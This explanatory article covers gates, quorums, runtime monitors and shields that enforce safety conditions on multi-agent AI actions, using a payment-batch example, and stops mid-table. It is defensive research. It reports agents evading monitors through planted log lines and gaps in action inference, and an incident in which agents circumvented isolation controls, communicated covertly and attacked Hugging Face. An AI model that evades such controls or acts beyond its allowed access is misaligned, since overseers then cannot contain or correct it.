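# Enforcing external safety conditions on the joint actions of AI agents

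## The problem and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out with tools, for example by sending messages, moving money or changing files. Sometimes several agents work on a task that ends in a single joint action, such as adopting a delivery plan, releasing software or making a batch of payments. Someone outside the group (an employer, a regulator or a bank) may have set a condition that the joint action must meet. The problem is how to prevent an action that fails the condition from taking effect, even when some of the agents malfunction or work against the others.

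Most of the methods come from two older fields, distributed computing and computer security. Since the early 1980s, researchers in distributed computing have studied how a group of computers can reach one decision even when some of them send false messages. They call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault, and the ability to withstand it Byzantine fault tolerance. Computer security contributes the idea of a checkpoint that every access to a protected resource must pass. Both fields have mostly worked with conditions that a program can check exactly. Some of the conditions people want to set on AI agents can't be checked exactly, so a trained model has to judge them.

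### A batch of payments

Suppose a company uses seven AI agents to make its outgoing payments. Each agent handles some of the suppliers and customers, and the agents combine their payments into a batch, which goes to the bank as a whole or not at all. Sending the batch is a *joint action*, a single action that consists of several agents' contributions and takes effect as a whole.

The company's finance office, which is not one of the seven, has set two conditions. No recipient may get more than 10,000 in a day, and no payment message (the line of free text on the recipient's bank statement) may contain personal data. Each condition is a *safety predicate*, a yes-or-no test that comes from outside the group and that an action must pass before it takes effect.

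A programmer can write the cap as a few lines of code that add up the day's payments to each recipient and compare each sum with 10,000, so the cap is a *written predicate*. The privacy condition is hard to write this way, because no list of forbidden words reliably separates harmless messages like "Invoice 2291" from messages that contain personal data, like "refund for Mrs Okafor's physiotherapy". The finance office therefore uses a trained classifier, which scores each message for how likely it is to contain personal data, and the batch fails if any score exceeds a fixed threshold. A test that a trained model computes is a *learned predicate*.

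*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) illustrates the same divide with a travel booking. It describes a system in which a single agent must supply a machine-checkable proof, before each use of a tool, that the step respects a contract. The spending limit of 2,000 euros is written as a formula. Whether a hotel is good enough is a matter of judgement, so the parties agree on a particular model and prompt when they sign, and the model's verdict "counts as the truth". The system also records each rating, so an agent that wants to book a hotel rated 5 when the contract requires 7 gains nothing by asking the model again.

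### Votes, quorums and certificates

The seven agents both compose and check the batch. After one of them assembles it, all seven examine it and vote. A participant that votes on a proposed action is a *validator*, and the number of validators is *n*, here 7. In other systems, the proposers and validators are different machines.

A *faulty*, or Byzantine, validator may behave in any way. It may vote for a batch that it has found to be over the cap, show one batch to three other validators and a different one to the rest, stay silent, or collude with another faulty validator. A validator counts as faulty whether the cause is a crash, a bug or a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice. The largest number of faulty validators that the design allows for is *f*, here two. This number is an assumption that someone has to justify, because nothing in the protocol measures it.

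A *correct* validator follows the protocol, but its judgment can still be wrong. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) calls such validators "honest" and stresses that this means they follow the procedure, not that they are right about the substance. In its opening example, several models review a request to give a software account write access to a live system. Each one authenticates itself, answers in time and signs a single vote, yet together they approve a change that crosses a boundary the account should never have crossed. Similarly, a correct validator among the seven can read the physiotherapy message and wrongly judge it harmless.

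The *quorum*, *q*, is the number of votes that a decision needs. With seven validators and up to two faults, it has to be five. If four votes were enough, two groups of four could share only one member. If that member were faulty, it could vote for a different batch in each group, and the bank would receive two conflicting batches, each with enough votes. Two groups of five always share at least three members (5 + 5 − 7 = 3). At most two of these are faulty, so at least one correct validator would have to vote for both batches, which correct validators don't do. A quorum of six would be just as safe, but then the two faulty validators could block every batch by staying silent.

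Five signed votes make a *certificate*, which proves the decision to anyone who can check the signatures. He and Yu require the votes to come from distinct validators and to refer to the same proposed action, system state and evidence, so that nobody can assemble a certificate from votes on different versions. For the payments, this means the same batch and the same record of what the company has already paid that day, because the cap is daily and a batch that is within it at nine in the morning may exceed it at noon.

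*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) is one origin of the idea of using this machinery for AI safety. It proposes running several AI modules in parallel on the same input, having them agree on one output through a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, and carrying out an action only after a quorum has signed it. Tolerating *f* faulty modules requires 3*f* + 1 modules in total, so four for one fault and seven for two. The modules should differ in architecture, training data and, ideally, vendor, because identical copies tend to make identical mistakes. The paper's precedent is the Space Shuttle, which flew with four computers that voted and a fifth, with independently written software, in reserve.

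In one of deVadoss and Artzt's illustrations, four of a car's five decision modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. That is the right outcome if the fifth module is faulty, but a terrible one if it is the only module that classified the object correctly. They acknowledge that a majority vote can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. Their design has no safety predicate apart from the vote, so an action counts as safe if enough modules choose it. They also concede that modules with a shared flaw could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and that the guarantee fails if a single flaw affects more than *f* modules. The paper proposes and argues for an architecture, but it reports no experiments and gives no guarantee for conditions that a model has to learn.

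### Agreement, passing the test, and safety

A certificate raises three separate questions: whether the group agreed, whether the agreed batch passes the test, and whether the test captures what is in fact safe. Confusing them makes it easy to mistake the certificate for proof that the batch is safe. He and Yu make nearly the same distinction between protocol agreement, semantic validity (whether the action meets the application's requirement) and execution safety (whether carrying it out leaves the system in an acceptable state).

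A group can agree on a batch that fails the safety condition. If the protocol only requires the seven to settle on one batch, they may all sign one that pays 11,000 to a single supplier, and the protocol will still have worked as designed. He and Yu prove a small theorem to this effect, without assuming any faulty validators. Enough correct validators endorse the same invalid action, every message is authentic, nobody votes twice, and the invalid action obtains its certificate. If the condition is a written predicate, every correct validator can run the code before it votes and refuse a batch that fails, so such a batch can collect at most two votes. Distributed computing researchers call this guarantee external validity.

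A batch can also pass the test and still do harm. A thief who controls four bank accounts can send an invoice for 8,000 from each of them, and the cap will stop none of the payments, though it will stop an honest supplier's invoice for 12,000. Neither more agreement nor stricter enforcement solves this problem. Ciliberto and colleagues say of their own system that enforcing a contract's clauses cannot fix a contract that has the wrong ones.

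With a learned predicate, it is less obvious how to classify a mistake. The privacy test in the example compares the classifier's score with the threshold. If the physiotherapy message gets a low score, the batch has passed, and the fault lies in the test, which failed to capture privacy. He and Yu instead define the predicate as the truth about the application, which validators can only estimate, so in their terms the same batch would be an invalid action that obtained a certificate. Either convention works if used consistently. Treating the score as the test lets people settle whether a batch passed by running the classifier again, provided that it returns the same score for the same message. Whether the message contained personal data is a separate question, on which the classifier may be wrong.

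### External and verifiable

The conditions are *external* in that the agents neither write nor change them. The finance office sets the cap of 10,000, the classifier and the threshold. The seven agents may choose any payments within those limits, but they cannot raise the cap, even by unanimous vote. An external condition therefore differs from a norm that the agents negotiate among themselves, which lasts only as long as they keep to it.

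More than one outside party may set conditions on the agents. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) specify a checkpoint for high-risk AI actions that has a root policy and an operational policy beneath it. The operational policy may add requirements, but it may not remove, weaken or reinterpret those of the root policy. Under this arrangement, the team that runs the seven agents day to day could lower the cap to 5,000 but could not raise it to 20,000.

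Agents can still influence an external condition. They write the messages that the classifier reads, so an agent that has learned which phrasings score low can use them without altering the classifier. The cap is less exposed to this because rewording a message does not change the sum of money involved.

A condition is *verifiable* if a third party, such as an auditor, can check afterwards that somebody applied the test to this batch and that the batch passed. Wu and colleagues built a small reference version of their checkpoint for financial transfers. It records the action in its final form, the policy versions, the evidence, the time and the steps that led to the decision, and a separately written program can replay the decision from that record. All 34 of their fixed test cases came out as specified, which they take to show only that the specification can run. They also say that a replay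 shows only that the decision follows from the recorded inputs, which may be false. An auditor with the batch, the day's ledger and the code can redo the finance office's sums in moments, but this won't reveal a payment that somebody left out of the ledger.

Without a replay, the auditor can still get weaker evidence from the certificate. If no more than two validators are faulty, at least three of the certificate's five signatures come from correct validators. If the protocol also requires validators to run the code before voting, at least three of them ran it.

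### The gate

A certificate can't block an action, so the system also needs a *gate*, the component that lets an action through to the world or blocks it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. When an agent attempts an action, a monitor sends a description of the action and its context to a separate policy engine. The monitor releases the action to the tool if the engine answers "allow". If the answer is "deny", the action is blocked and the agent receives an explanation. In the payment example, the gate stands between the agents and the bank. Before paying, it checks the certificate's five signatures and confirms that the batch is the one the validators signed.

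The gate must pay the exact batch it checked because, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, swapping the input after the check defeats even a flawless checker. The gate must also pay only once per approval. Wu and colleagues tested single use by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each of 100 trials.

All of this requires every action to pass through the gate before it takes effect. In computer security, this principle is called complete mediation, and Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975. If one of the seven agents holds a second set of bank credentials, neither the votes nor the predicates constrain the payments it makes with them. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the deployment provides complete mediation, since their specification does not establish it. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists some of the routes that a deployment has to close,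 including automatic retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a service and background processes. It warns that adding a log entry closes none of them, because a log records a payment without preventing it. *Governed MCP* (2026) shows that claims of complete mediation also need testing. Its author withdrew a claim of "100% mediated" after a recount found that 43 of 59 paths were mediated.

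An incident in July 2026 showed how such a condition can fail at scale. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated over an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that its models had circumvented the controls meant to keep them off the internet. A protocol with 3*f* + 1 participants allows for fewer than a third of them to be faulty, and 700 out of 1,200 is well over half, although these agents were not validators and no vote was involved.

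The simplest way to meet the condition is to run the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only exit is the gate, and to keep the bank credentials where no agent can read them. Ciliberto and colleagues show that such isolation is sufficient for one agent. They add that it isn't necessary, because an agent may keep some direct access if it couldn't use that access to break the condition. For instance, the seven agents could read the ledger without going through the gate.

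Isolating the agents also doesn't limit what people pay. If the agents' batch pays a supplier 7,000 in the morning and a clerk in the finance office pays the same supplier 6,000 by hand in the afternoon, the supplier has received 13,000, which exceeds the cap even though the batch was within it. To prevent this, the gate has to control every payment from the account, whoever makes it. Otherwise the cap applies only to what the agents pay, which is not the condition the finance office wrote down.

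## Writing the safety condition as a rule

The gate has to decide on a batch before the bank carries it out, using only the history so far and the batch itself. It therefore can't enforce any condition that requires knowing what the agents will do next, however precisely the condition is written.

### Conditions that a gate can enforce

A *trace* is the ordered sequence of everything the seven agents do to the outside world. A policy divides possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A *bad prefix* is a finite history after which no continuation is acceptable. For example, once a supplier has received 11,000 on a Tuesday, nothing the agents do later can bring Tuesday's total back under the cap. A policy is a *safety property* if every unacceptable trace has a bad prefix, so each violation happens at a definite moment and is final. The cap is a safety property, and so is the rule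 that a supplier receives nothing more after the finance office has removed it from the approved list. For such a policy, the gate's safety predicate checks whether adding a batch would make the history a bad prefix.

"Every payment must eventually get a confirmation" is a different kind of rule, because only an endless trace without the confirmation can break it. If a supplier hasn't confirmed after a year, the confirmation may still arrive the next day.

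Schneider showed in 2000 that execution monitors, which watch a running program and stop it before a forbidden step, can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress an action and reinsert it later. An edit automaton can enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment in a buffer until its confirmation comes, then releasing the two together. If no confirmation comes, the payment never happens, so the rule is not broken.

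*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows why a gate in front of irreversible actions loses this power. The gate has to allow or refuse the payment before the confirmation arrives. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money is gone. If it refuses, it may have stopped the first step of a run in which the confirmation would have followed.

The argument depends on the strict requirement that the gate pass every action of a compliant run unchanged and without delay. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the confirmation is. If it is the supplier's receipt for the money, holding the payment back guarantees that no receipt arrives. If it is a signature from the finance office, the gate can require the signature first, but it then enforces a different rule, "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property. Rewriting an "eventually" as a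 "not before" is often the practical solution. A deadline such as "within a day" gives each violation a definite moment, but the rule is then broken by the passing of time, which no gate can block.

For the same reason, a gate can block unsafe actions and still leave the work undone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that handled transactions. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study that nobody had replicated when the survey was written.

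### Ray's theorem

Ray makes the limit exact for gates that run an automaton, a machine that reads one action at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. In Ray's version the automaton also has a few registers, which can store data such as an account number, and counters, including a separate one for each recipient. It may put yes-or-no questions to an outside source, for instance whether a supplier is on the approved list, and the theorem takes the answers to be correct. (Ray deals with fallible answers separately, by statistical means.)

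The gate must be *sound*, meaning that the actions that take effect never contain a bad prefix, whatever the agents propose. It must also be *transparent*, meaning that it changes nothing if everything the agents propose complies. Refusing everything is sound but not transparent. The theorem is that such a gate can be both sound and transparent for a nonempty policy (one that at least one trace satisfies) exactly when the policy is a safety property and an automaton of the same kind can recognise its *good prefixes*, the histories that contain no bad prefix.

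Half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agents and refuses any action that would take the automaton into a bad state. The other half covers policies that aren't safety properties. For any such policy, some unacceptable trace has only good prefixes, each of which could still be extended to an acceptable trace. If the agents propose this trace one action at a time, the history at every step matches the start of some acceptable trace, so a transparent gate has to allow the next action. It therefore allows the whole unacceptable trace and isn't sound. Ray also shows that deciding partly at random doesn't help the gate here. Substituting another action, such as a smaller payment, doesn't help either, although it can make a refusal less disruptive.

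### The cap, step by step

Ray gives an automaton for a daily cap per recipient. With the finance office's numbers it works as follows:

1. Each pair of a recipient and a day has its own counter, which starts at 0.
2. A payment arrives with a recipient, an amount (a whole number, never negative) and a day. A trusted clock supplies the day, so the agents can't choose it.
3. The automaton adds the amount to the counter for that recipient and day, and compares the sum with 10,000.
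4. If the sum is at most 10,000, it becomes the new value of the counter. If it is higher, the automaton enters a bad state, which it can never leave.

The gate refuses any payment that would put the automaton in the bad state, and the counter keeps its old value. Suppose a supplier gets 7,000 in the morning. At noon the agents propose another 6,000, which would bring the total to 13,000, so the gate refuses and the counter stays at 7,000. At four o'clock they propose 3,000, which would bring the total to exactly 10,000, and the gate allows it. Each day has a new counter, so nobody needs to reset the old one.

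Because a batch is all or nothing, the gate should run through it on a copy of the counters and keep the copy only if every payment passes. Otherwise a refused batch would use up part of the cap for suppliers who were never paid. Adding whole numbers gives the same result on every machine, so all seven validators will reach the same verdict if they start from the same counters.

### Checking the rules before they run

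A set of rules is easy to run, but it can be impossible to work out in advance what the rules will do. One basic check is whether they can ever refuse anything, since a rule with a mistake in it may never fire. Ray proves that no program can perform this check for every rule set once the rules may use two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero.

The proof uses Minsky machines, which are programs with two counters. Their instructions add one to a counter, subtract one from it (or jump elsewhere if it is already zero), or halt. No general method can tell whether a given Minsky machine ever halts. Ray turns any such machine into a rule set that executes one instruction each time a certain action occurs, with "halt" as the bad state. The rule set can fire if and only if the machine halts, so no program can always tell in advance whether a rule set can fire. The gate can still enforce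 these rules one action at a time.

Ray then describes a restricted class of rules for which the check is possible. In these rules, counters only go up, and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the pending amount, with a fixed number. Rules about a recipient use only that recipient's counters. Spending caps, rate limits, "log in before you read" and "nothing after revocation" all belong to this class.

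Two observations simplify the check. Once a counter has passed 10,000, the exact amount no longer matters, so the checker can treat everything above 10,000 as a single value and has only 10,002 values to consider. Recipients also don't affect one another. If a sequence of payments breaks the cap for one supplier, the payments to that supplier break it on their own, so the checker has to follow only one supplier, however many the company has. This puts the problem in PSPACE, so the check's memory use grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although its running time may grow exponentially.

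Small changes can take a rule outside this class. If a refund should free up room under the cap, the counter has to go down. The rule "never pay out more than customers have paid in" compares two growing counters, and Ray notes that such comparisons can bring back the power of counters that go down. A particular rule outside the class may still be easy to check, but Ray's result doesn't guarantee it. Ray gives a written proof of the result and a program that tests the simplification against real counters, for caps up to three and traces up to five actions. Ray describes the program as a regression check, not a mechanised proof.

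### Languages for writing policies

Few people would want to write automata by hand, so researchers have designed rule languages for tool calls, such as AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun) and Progent (Shi and colleagues). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rules for guards of this type: refuse a transfer above a set amount, restrict the agent to a list of tools, and ask the user before deleting anything. A limit of 10,000 per transfer is weaker than the finance office's cap, because payments of 7,000 and 6,000 to the same supplier would both pass.

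Sources differ on how much history these languages can use. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) classes both as stateless, meaning that they judge each call in isolation. Kekatos and colleagues largely agree, but add that some engines of this kind keep state, and that programmers can build a check on past actions with enough custom code. Ray counts both among the gates that the theorem covers, which may have counters. Such a rule requires people to trust only the engine and the assumption that a tool does what its name and arguments indicate. That assumption is reasonable for a payment interface with fields for recipient and amount, but it fails for a tool that runs arbitrary programs.

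*Metric first-order temporal logic* is a language for writing rules about the past. "First-order" means that a rule can apply to every payee or every file, "temporal" that it can require something to have happened earlier, and "metric" that it can set a time window. A rule might allow a transfer only to a payee who already appears in the account records, or an export only if consent was given within the past 24 hours. MonPoly, an existing program, reads a log of events and reports every point at which a formula in this language fails. The policy's author writes the formula and doesn't have to write code to keep track of past events.

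Kekatos and colleagues tested this approach on recorded runs from published benchmarks. AgentDojo contains office and banking tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions in text that the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks made up of calls that look harmless individually. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one class of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sharing. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo runs by the model GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. On the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because those tasks are about paying people.

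They trace the false alarms to the records. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because AgentDojo gives the user only a single message at the start. On these runs, "pay only after approval" amounts to "never pay", and a list of keywords would have worked as well. In τ-bench, a benchmark where the user and agent converse throughout the task, 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before the agent changes anything. None of the three benchmarks they audited for these rules records real times, so they could test rules with time windows only on logs they had written themselves.

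The logic did better where the records held useful history. On the banking tasks, flagging only transfers to unknown payees, rather than every unapproved transfer, cut the false-alarm rate from 44% to 24% but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs by GPT-4o, but across 700 harmless banking runs by all the recorded models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

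False entries in the log can defeat this rule. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line, formatted like a directory entry, that named the attacker's account. The account then counted as known, and 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs passed. They repaired the rule by accepting a payee only if a lookup that the agent itself had made returned the name. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms did not change. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get through. The payment agents would face the same attack, because anyone can send them an invoice with a line that looks like an entry in the supplier list.

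Sistla and colleagues built Tether for agents that run commands on a computer, where a command's effects may be hard to tell from its text. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. From this record it infers a series of abstract actions. There are eleven kinds, including reading, copying and uploading. If the policy allows every action in the series, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

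The policies use labels instead of counters. Each file has a label such as "Public" or "Sensitive", and a copy takes on the label of the original. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. One rule covers chains of copies of any length. But the published grammar has no arithmetic, so it can't express the 10,000 cap. It can express a substitute for the privacy condition that needs no classifier, which is to refuse any message from an agent that has read the customer file. This would stop the message about physiotherapy, but it would also stop "Invoice 2291" if the agent had looked up the customer first.

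Tether's policies are definitions in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so people can prove theorems about a policy before they use it. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a policy with 24 rules, for action sequences of any length. One is that if the agent's context (the text its model works from) contains no secret data at the start of a run, none enters it later. A language model helps find the proofs, but nobody has to trust it, because a small program inside Lean checks each one.

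These proofs are about the abstract actions. They don't show that Tether infers the right actions from what a command did, and they assume that the operating system, the recording tool and the network proxy can be trusted. Sistla and colleagues looked for gaps in the inference with random tests and with an agent told to get past the monitor. On ten tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they closed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name.

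On two benchmarks of programming and system administration, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. By comparison, Auto Mode, the language-model-based monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the attacks with 9.7% false alarms. When also given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% with 3.5% false alarms. Tether's perfect score covers only attacks in which it could trace and model every action. By the paper's count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require understanding content, for example when an agent puts malicious code into a file that it may edit, and no formal monitor can handle those runs. The policy was also refined using benchmark traces, so the results are weak evidence of how well a policy would work on new tasks.

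### From a sentence to a formula

The finance office wrote that no recipient may get more than 10,000 in a day, and somebody had to decide what that means before turning it into an automaton. The automaton above treats "a day" as a calendar day, so a supplier can get 10,000 at ten to midnight and another 10,000 twenty minutes later. If the office meant any 24 hours, the automaton enforces the wrong rule, even though it works as designed. A rolling window would also need a sum that falls as old payments drop out of it, which the simple upward counter can't provide. "Recipient" is also ambiguous, since it could mean an account or the company that owns it.

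Language models can do the translation, but not yet reliably. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept their meaning. Wrong translations are often well formed, so a syntax check won't catch them. This evidence is indirect because PDDL describes tasks, not safety rules, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty.

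Different parts of a sentence may also need different formal languages. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) split each clause of a policy into parts about place, time and the meaning of text, each with its own monitor. Their example is a military rule that casualty records may go only to facilities with a medical-sharing arrangement, and only with authority for that casualty. They argue that first-order temporal logic can't in general express the part about place, because a record can travel through any number of links, and the links change while the agent works. The part about meaning still needs a monitor that can interpret text.

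*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) translates policy text into rules that a guard enforces while the agents run. Before the agents start, a language model breaks the policy into single statements and turns them into yes-or-no facts and rules that combine those facts. For example, "Do not publish sensitive info" becomes *not (sensitive_info and publish_content)*. An expert may review the result. During a run, the guard examines every message between agents and every action. A second model picks the facts that seem relevant and decides which are true, and a verifier checks whether they satisfy the rules. Another component keeps a threat score for each agent, and a referee model makes the final decision.

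The formula in the example is exact, but its two facts aren't, because deciding whether something is "sensitive" is as hard as it was before the translation. The rules also can't do arithmetic, since they combine only yes-or-no facts. The daily cap would have to appear as a single fact like *recipient_over_cap*, and a language model would have to judge whether it holds.

Yang and colleagues show the problem with the rule "Do not delete critical system files". An agent tried to delete a temporary log file, and the model wrongly marked the file as critical because it associated logs with the system. The deletion therefore formally broke the rule, but the referee allowed it. Afterwards an expert redefined "critical" to cover only files in two system folders. A program can check that exactly, but the rule no longer protects a company's main database if it is stored elsewhere.

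In another of their cases, a user asked for a summary of information about dark-net markets. The keywords led the model to mark the activity as illegal, and the referee again overruled the finding. The referee was right both times, but because it can set aside a broken rule, the formula is only advisory. Ray's theorem assumes a gate that refuses every action leading to a bad state, so its guarantee doesn't apply here. In the terms used for the payment example, QuadSentinel computes a learned predicate, with written rules as one of its inputs. A policy can also leave something out. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that creates thousands of empty files, which the guard allows because no rule covers this.

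With Reddit's content rules as its policy, the guard blocked 85.2% of the harmful cases in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts, and 2.3% of the harmless ones. It added about a third to the running time. On ST-WebAgentBench, a set of web-based office tasks, it caught 10.1 percentage points more of the unsafe cases than ShieldAgent, an earlier guard that estimates the probability of a violation, and its false-alarm rate was one point lower. The guard still missed about one harmful case in seven on AgentHarm, and is far less reliable than a validator that runs the code for the cap.

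The guard's verdicts depend on how reliable its facts are. Normally it updates only the tenth or so of its facts that seem most relevant. When Yang and colleagues had it update all of them in one experiment, it caught no more harmful cases, and false alarms rose from 2.3% to 7.4%. Updating more facts could not have made the verdicts worse if those facts had been reliable.

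## Conditions that only the combined action can break

A program can check the payment cap exactly, but it can miss a violation if it checks each agent's payments separately. Suppose two of the seven agents each want to pay 6,000 to the same supplier on the same day, and each agent tests its own payments before adding them to the batch. Both tests pass because 6,000 is below the 10,000 cap, but the two payments total 12,000.

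The gate catches the violation because it adds up the whole batch. This works only if every contribution passes through one point before any of them takes effect, and some groups have no such point. Cars driving in a column may have no central computer to approve each use of the brakes, and payment agents at two branches with separate banks may not see each other's ledgers. Each agent in such a group needs a rule it can follow alone, and together the rules must keep the group within the condition.

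### What individual limits cost

The simplest rule of this kind is a fixed limit for each agent. Suppose two agents each pay a supplier between 0 and 10 thousand, in whole thousands, and their combined payments are capped at 10 thousand. If one pays nothing, the other has 11 permitted amounts. If one pays 1,000, the other has 10, and so on down to one. In total, 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66 pairs respect the cap.

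Limits of *a* and *b* thousand are safe only if *a* + *b* is at most 10, because both agents may reach their limits on the same day. They allow (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) pairs, which is largest, at 36, when *a* and *b* are both 5. The limits then forbid the other 30 harmless pairs. For instance, one agent can't pay 7,000 even if the other pays nothing.

The loss grows quickly with the number of agents. With all seven agents, 19,448 combinations stay within the cap. The best fixed limits (2,000 for three agents and 1,000 for the other four) allow 3³ × 2⁴ = 432 of them, or about 2%. These counts treat every combination as equally useful, so the practical loss is smaller if most invoices are small.

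Some conditions leave agents no freedom to choose independently. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives the example of a rule that an even number of agents must take a certain action. If even one agent may choose freely, the number can be odd, so the agents have to communicate or fix every choice in advance.

### Computing a shield from a model

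The cap is an easy condition in one respect, because refusing a payment is always safe. Other conditions need foresight. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, ten metres behind a stationary one, will crash if it can brake by only 2 metres per second each second. No safe action is left at that point, so the check has to come earlier.

A *shield* provides this foresight. Its designers compute it in advance from a model of the environment, and it forbids or replaces any action after which a violation might become unavoidable. Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error and may try unsafe actions along the way. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended shields from one learning agent to several. One of their examples has a blue and an orange agent in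 a row of six cells, where they must never collide. The computation goes as follows:

1. The designers write a coarse model of the environment. Here it records only the distance between the agents and how each pair of moves changes it.
2. They write the condition as an automaton, much like the one for the cap, with a bad state for a collision.
3. They combine the two into a game. In each round the environment presents a situation, and the agents, treated as a single player, answer with a joint action.
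4. A program starts with all states in which nothing has gone wrong. It deletes every state where the environment can present a situation that leaves the agents no joint action for staying inside the set. It repeats this until nothing more drops out. The states that remain form the *winning region*.
5. The shield allows a joint action if it leads to another state in the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes one that does, changing as few agents' actions as possible.

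If blue stands directly to the left of orange, and blue chooses "stay" while orange chooses "left", the shield changes orange's move to "stay". The model can leave out walls and rewards, but it has to cover every way the distance can change. If a real robot can slide two cells on a wet floor and the model allows only one, the guarantee no longer holds.

### One shield, several, or one for each agent

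A *central shield* receives every agent's proposed action. It allows all behaviour that is safe according to the model, so with the two payers it would allow all 66 pairs. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested one on four grid maps with two agents each. The agents never collided, and on three of the maps they needed fewer steps to reach their targets than agents using the same learning method without a shield. The researchers also tried raising the penalty for collisions instead of using a shield, with a simpler learning method. This did not reliably eliminate collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

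The drawback is that the game grows exponentially with the number of agents. On these maps, the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents.

Their alternative was a set of *factored shields*. Each shield is responsible for one part of the map, such as a three-by-three block of cells, and for whichever agents are in it. An agent can cross into another block only if both shields allow it, and otherwise it stays put. In two navigation tasks with four agents, this prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes, compared with about 207 and 14,419 collisions without shields. However, agents may have to wait at a border even when crossing would be safe. On one of the two-agent maps, the average reward was 38, compared with 74 under the central shield. The researchers also had to divide up the maps by hand.

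*Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding* describes *dynamic shields*, which merge and split according to the state of the environment, so the division of work among them changes as the agents move. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that a design of this type by Xiao, Lyu and Dolan looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can't guarantee safety beyond them.

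Central, factored and dynamic shields all require communication while the agents act. Melcer and colleagues removed this requirement by giving each agent its own shield. These shields must be *Cartesian*, meaning that every combination of individually permitted actions is safe, as with the limits of 5 and 5. They must also be *unambiguous*, meaning that each agent can work out its shield's next state from what it observes, without knowing what the others did.

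Their algorithm restricts a central shield. For each situation, it picks one safe joint action, then goes through the agents and tries to add further actions for each. It keeps an addition only if every resulting combination is safe and unambiguous. For the two payers, the result depends on the starting point. From 5,000 and 5,000, the algorithm arrives at the 36 pairs. From 0 and 0, it allows one agent every amount up to 10,000, so the other can't pay anything and only 11 pairs remain. Melcer and colleagues describe this effect as a "right of way", in which one agent keeps its freedom and the other has to accommodate whatever it does.

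They report that their decentralised shields kept most of the actions that the central shields allowed, and that the agents performed about as well. In a summary of the grid experiments, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in training or evaluation with shields, against thousands in training without one. The central shield of 2021 is therefore used mainly as an input to methods like this one, so it must still be computed.

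The 2022 algorithm requires that all agents can work out the same description of the situation. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, addressed the case in which agents observe different things. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they removed the need to supply a model and a safety condition. Such a shield has to learn what is unsafe, so it is closer to a learned predicate than to the cap.

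In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) let each agent's shield use that agent's past observations to narrow down which state the group might be in. They compared a cautious shield, which often makes agents stand still, with the most permissive one their method can produce. The agents chose at random among the permitted actions on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. A shield fails when it can't offer its agent any action that is guaranteed to be safe.

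| Agents | How far each sees | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
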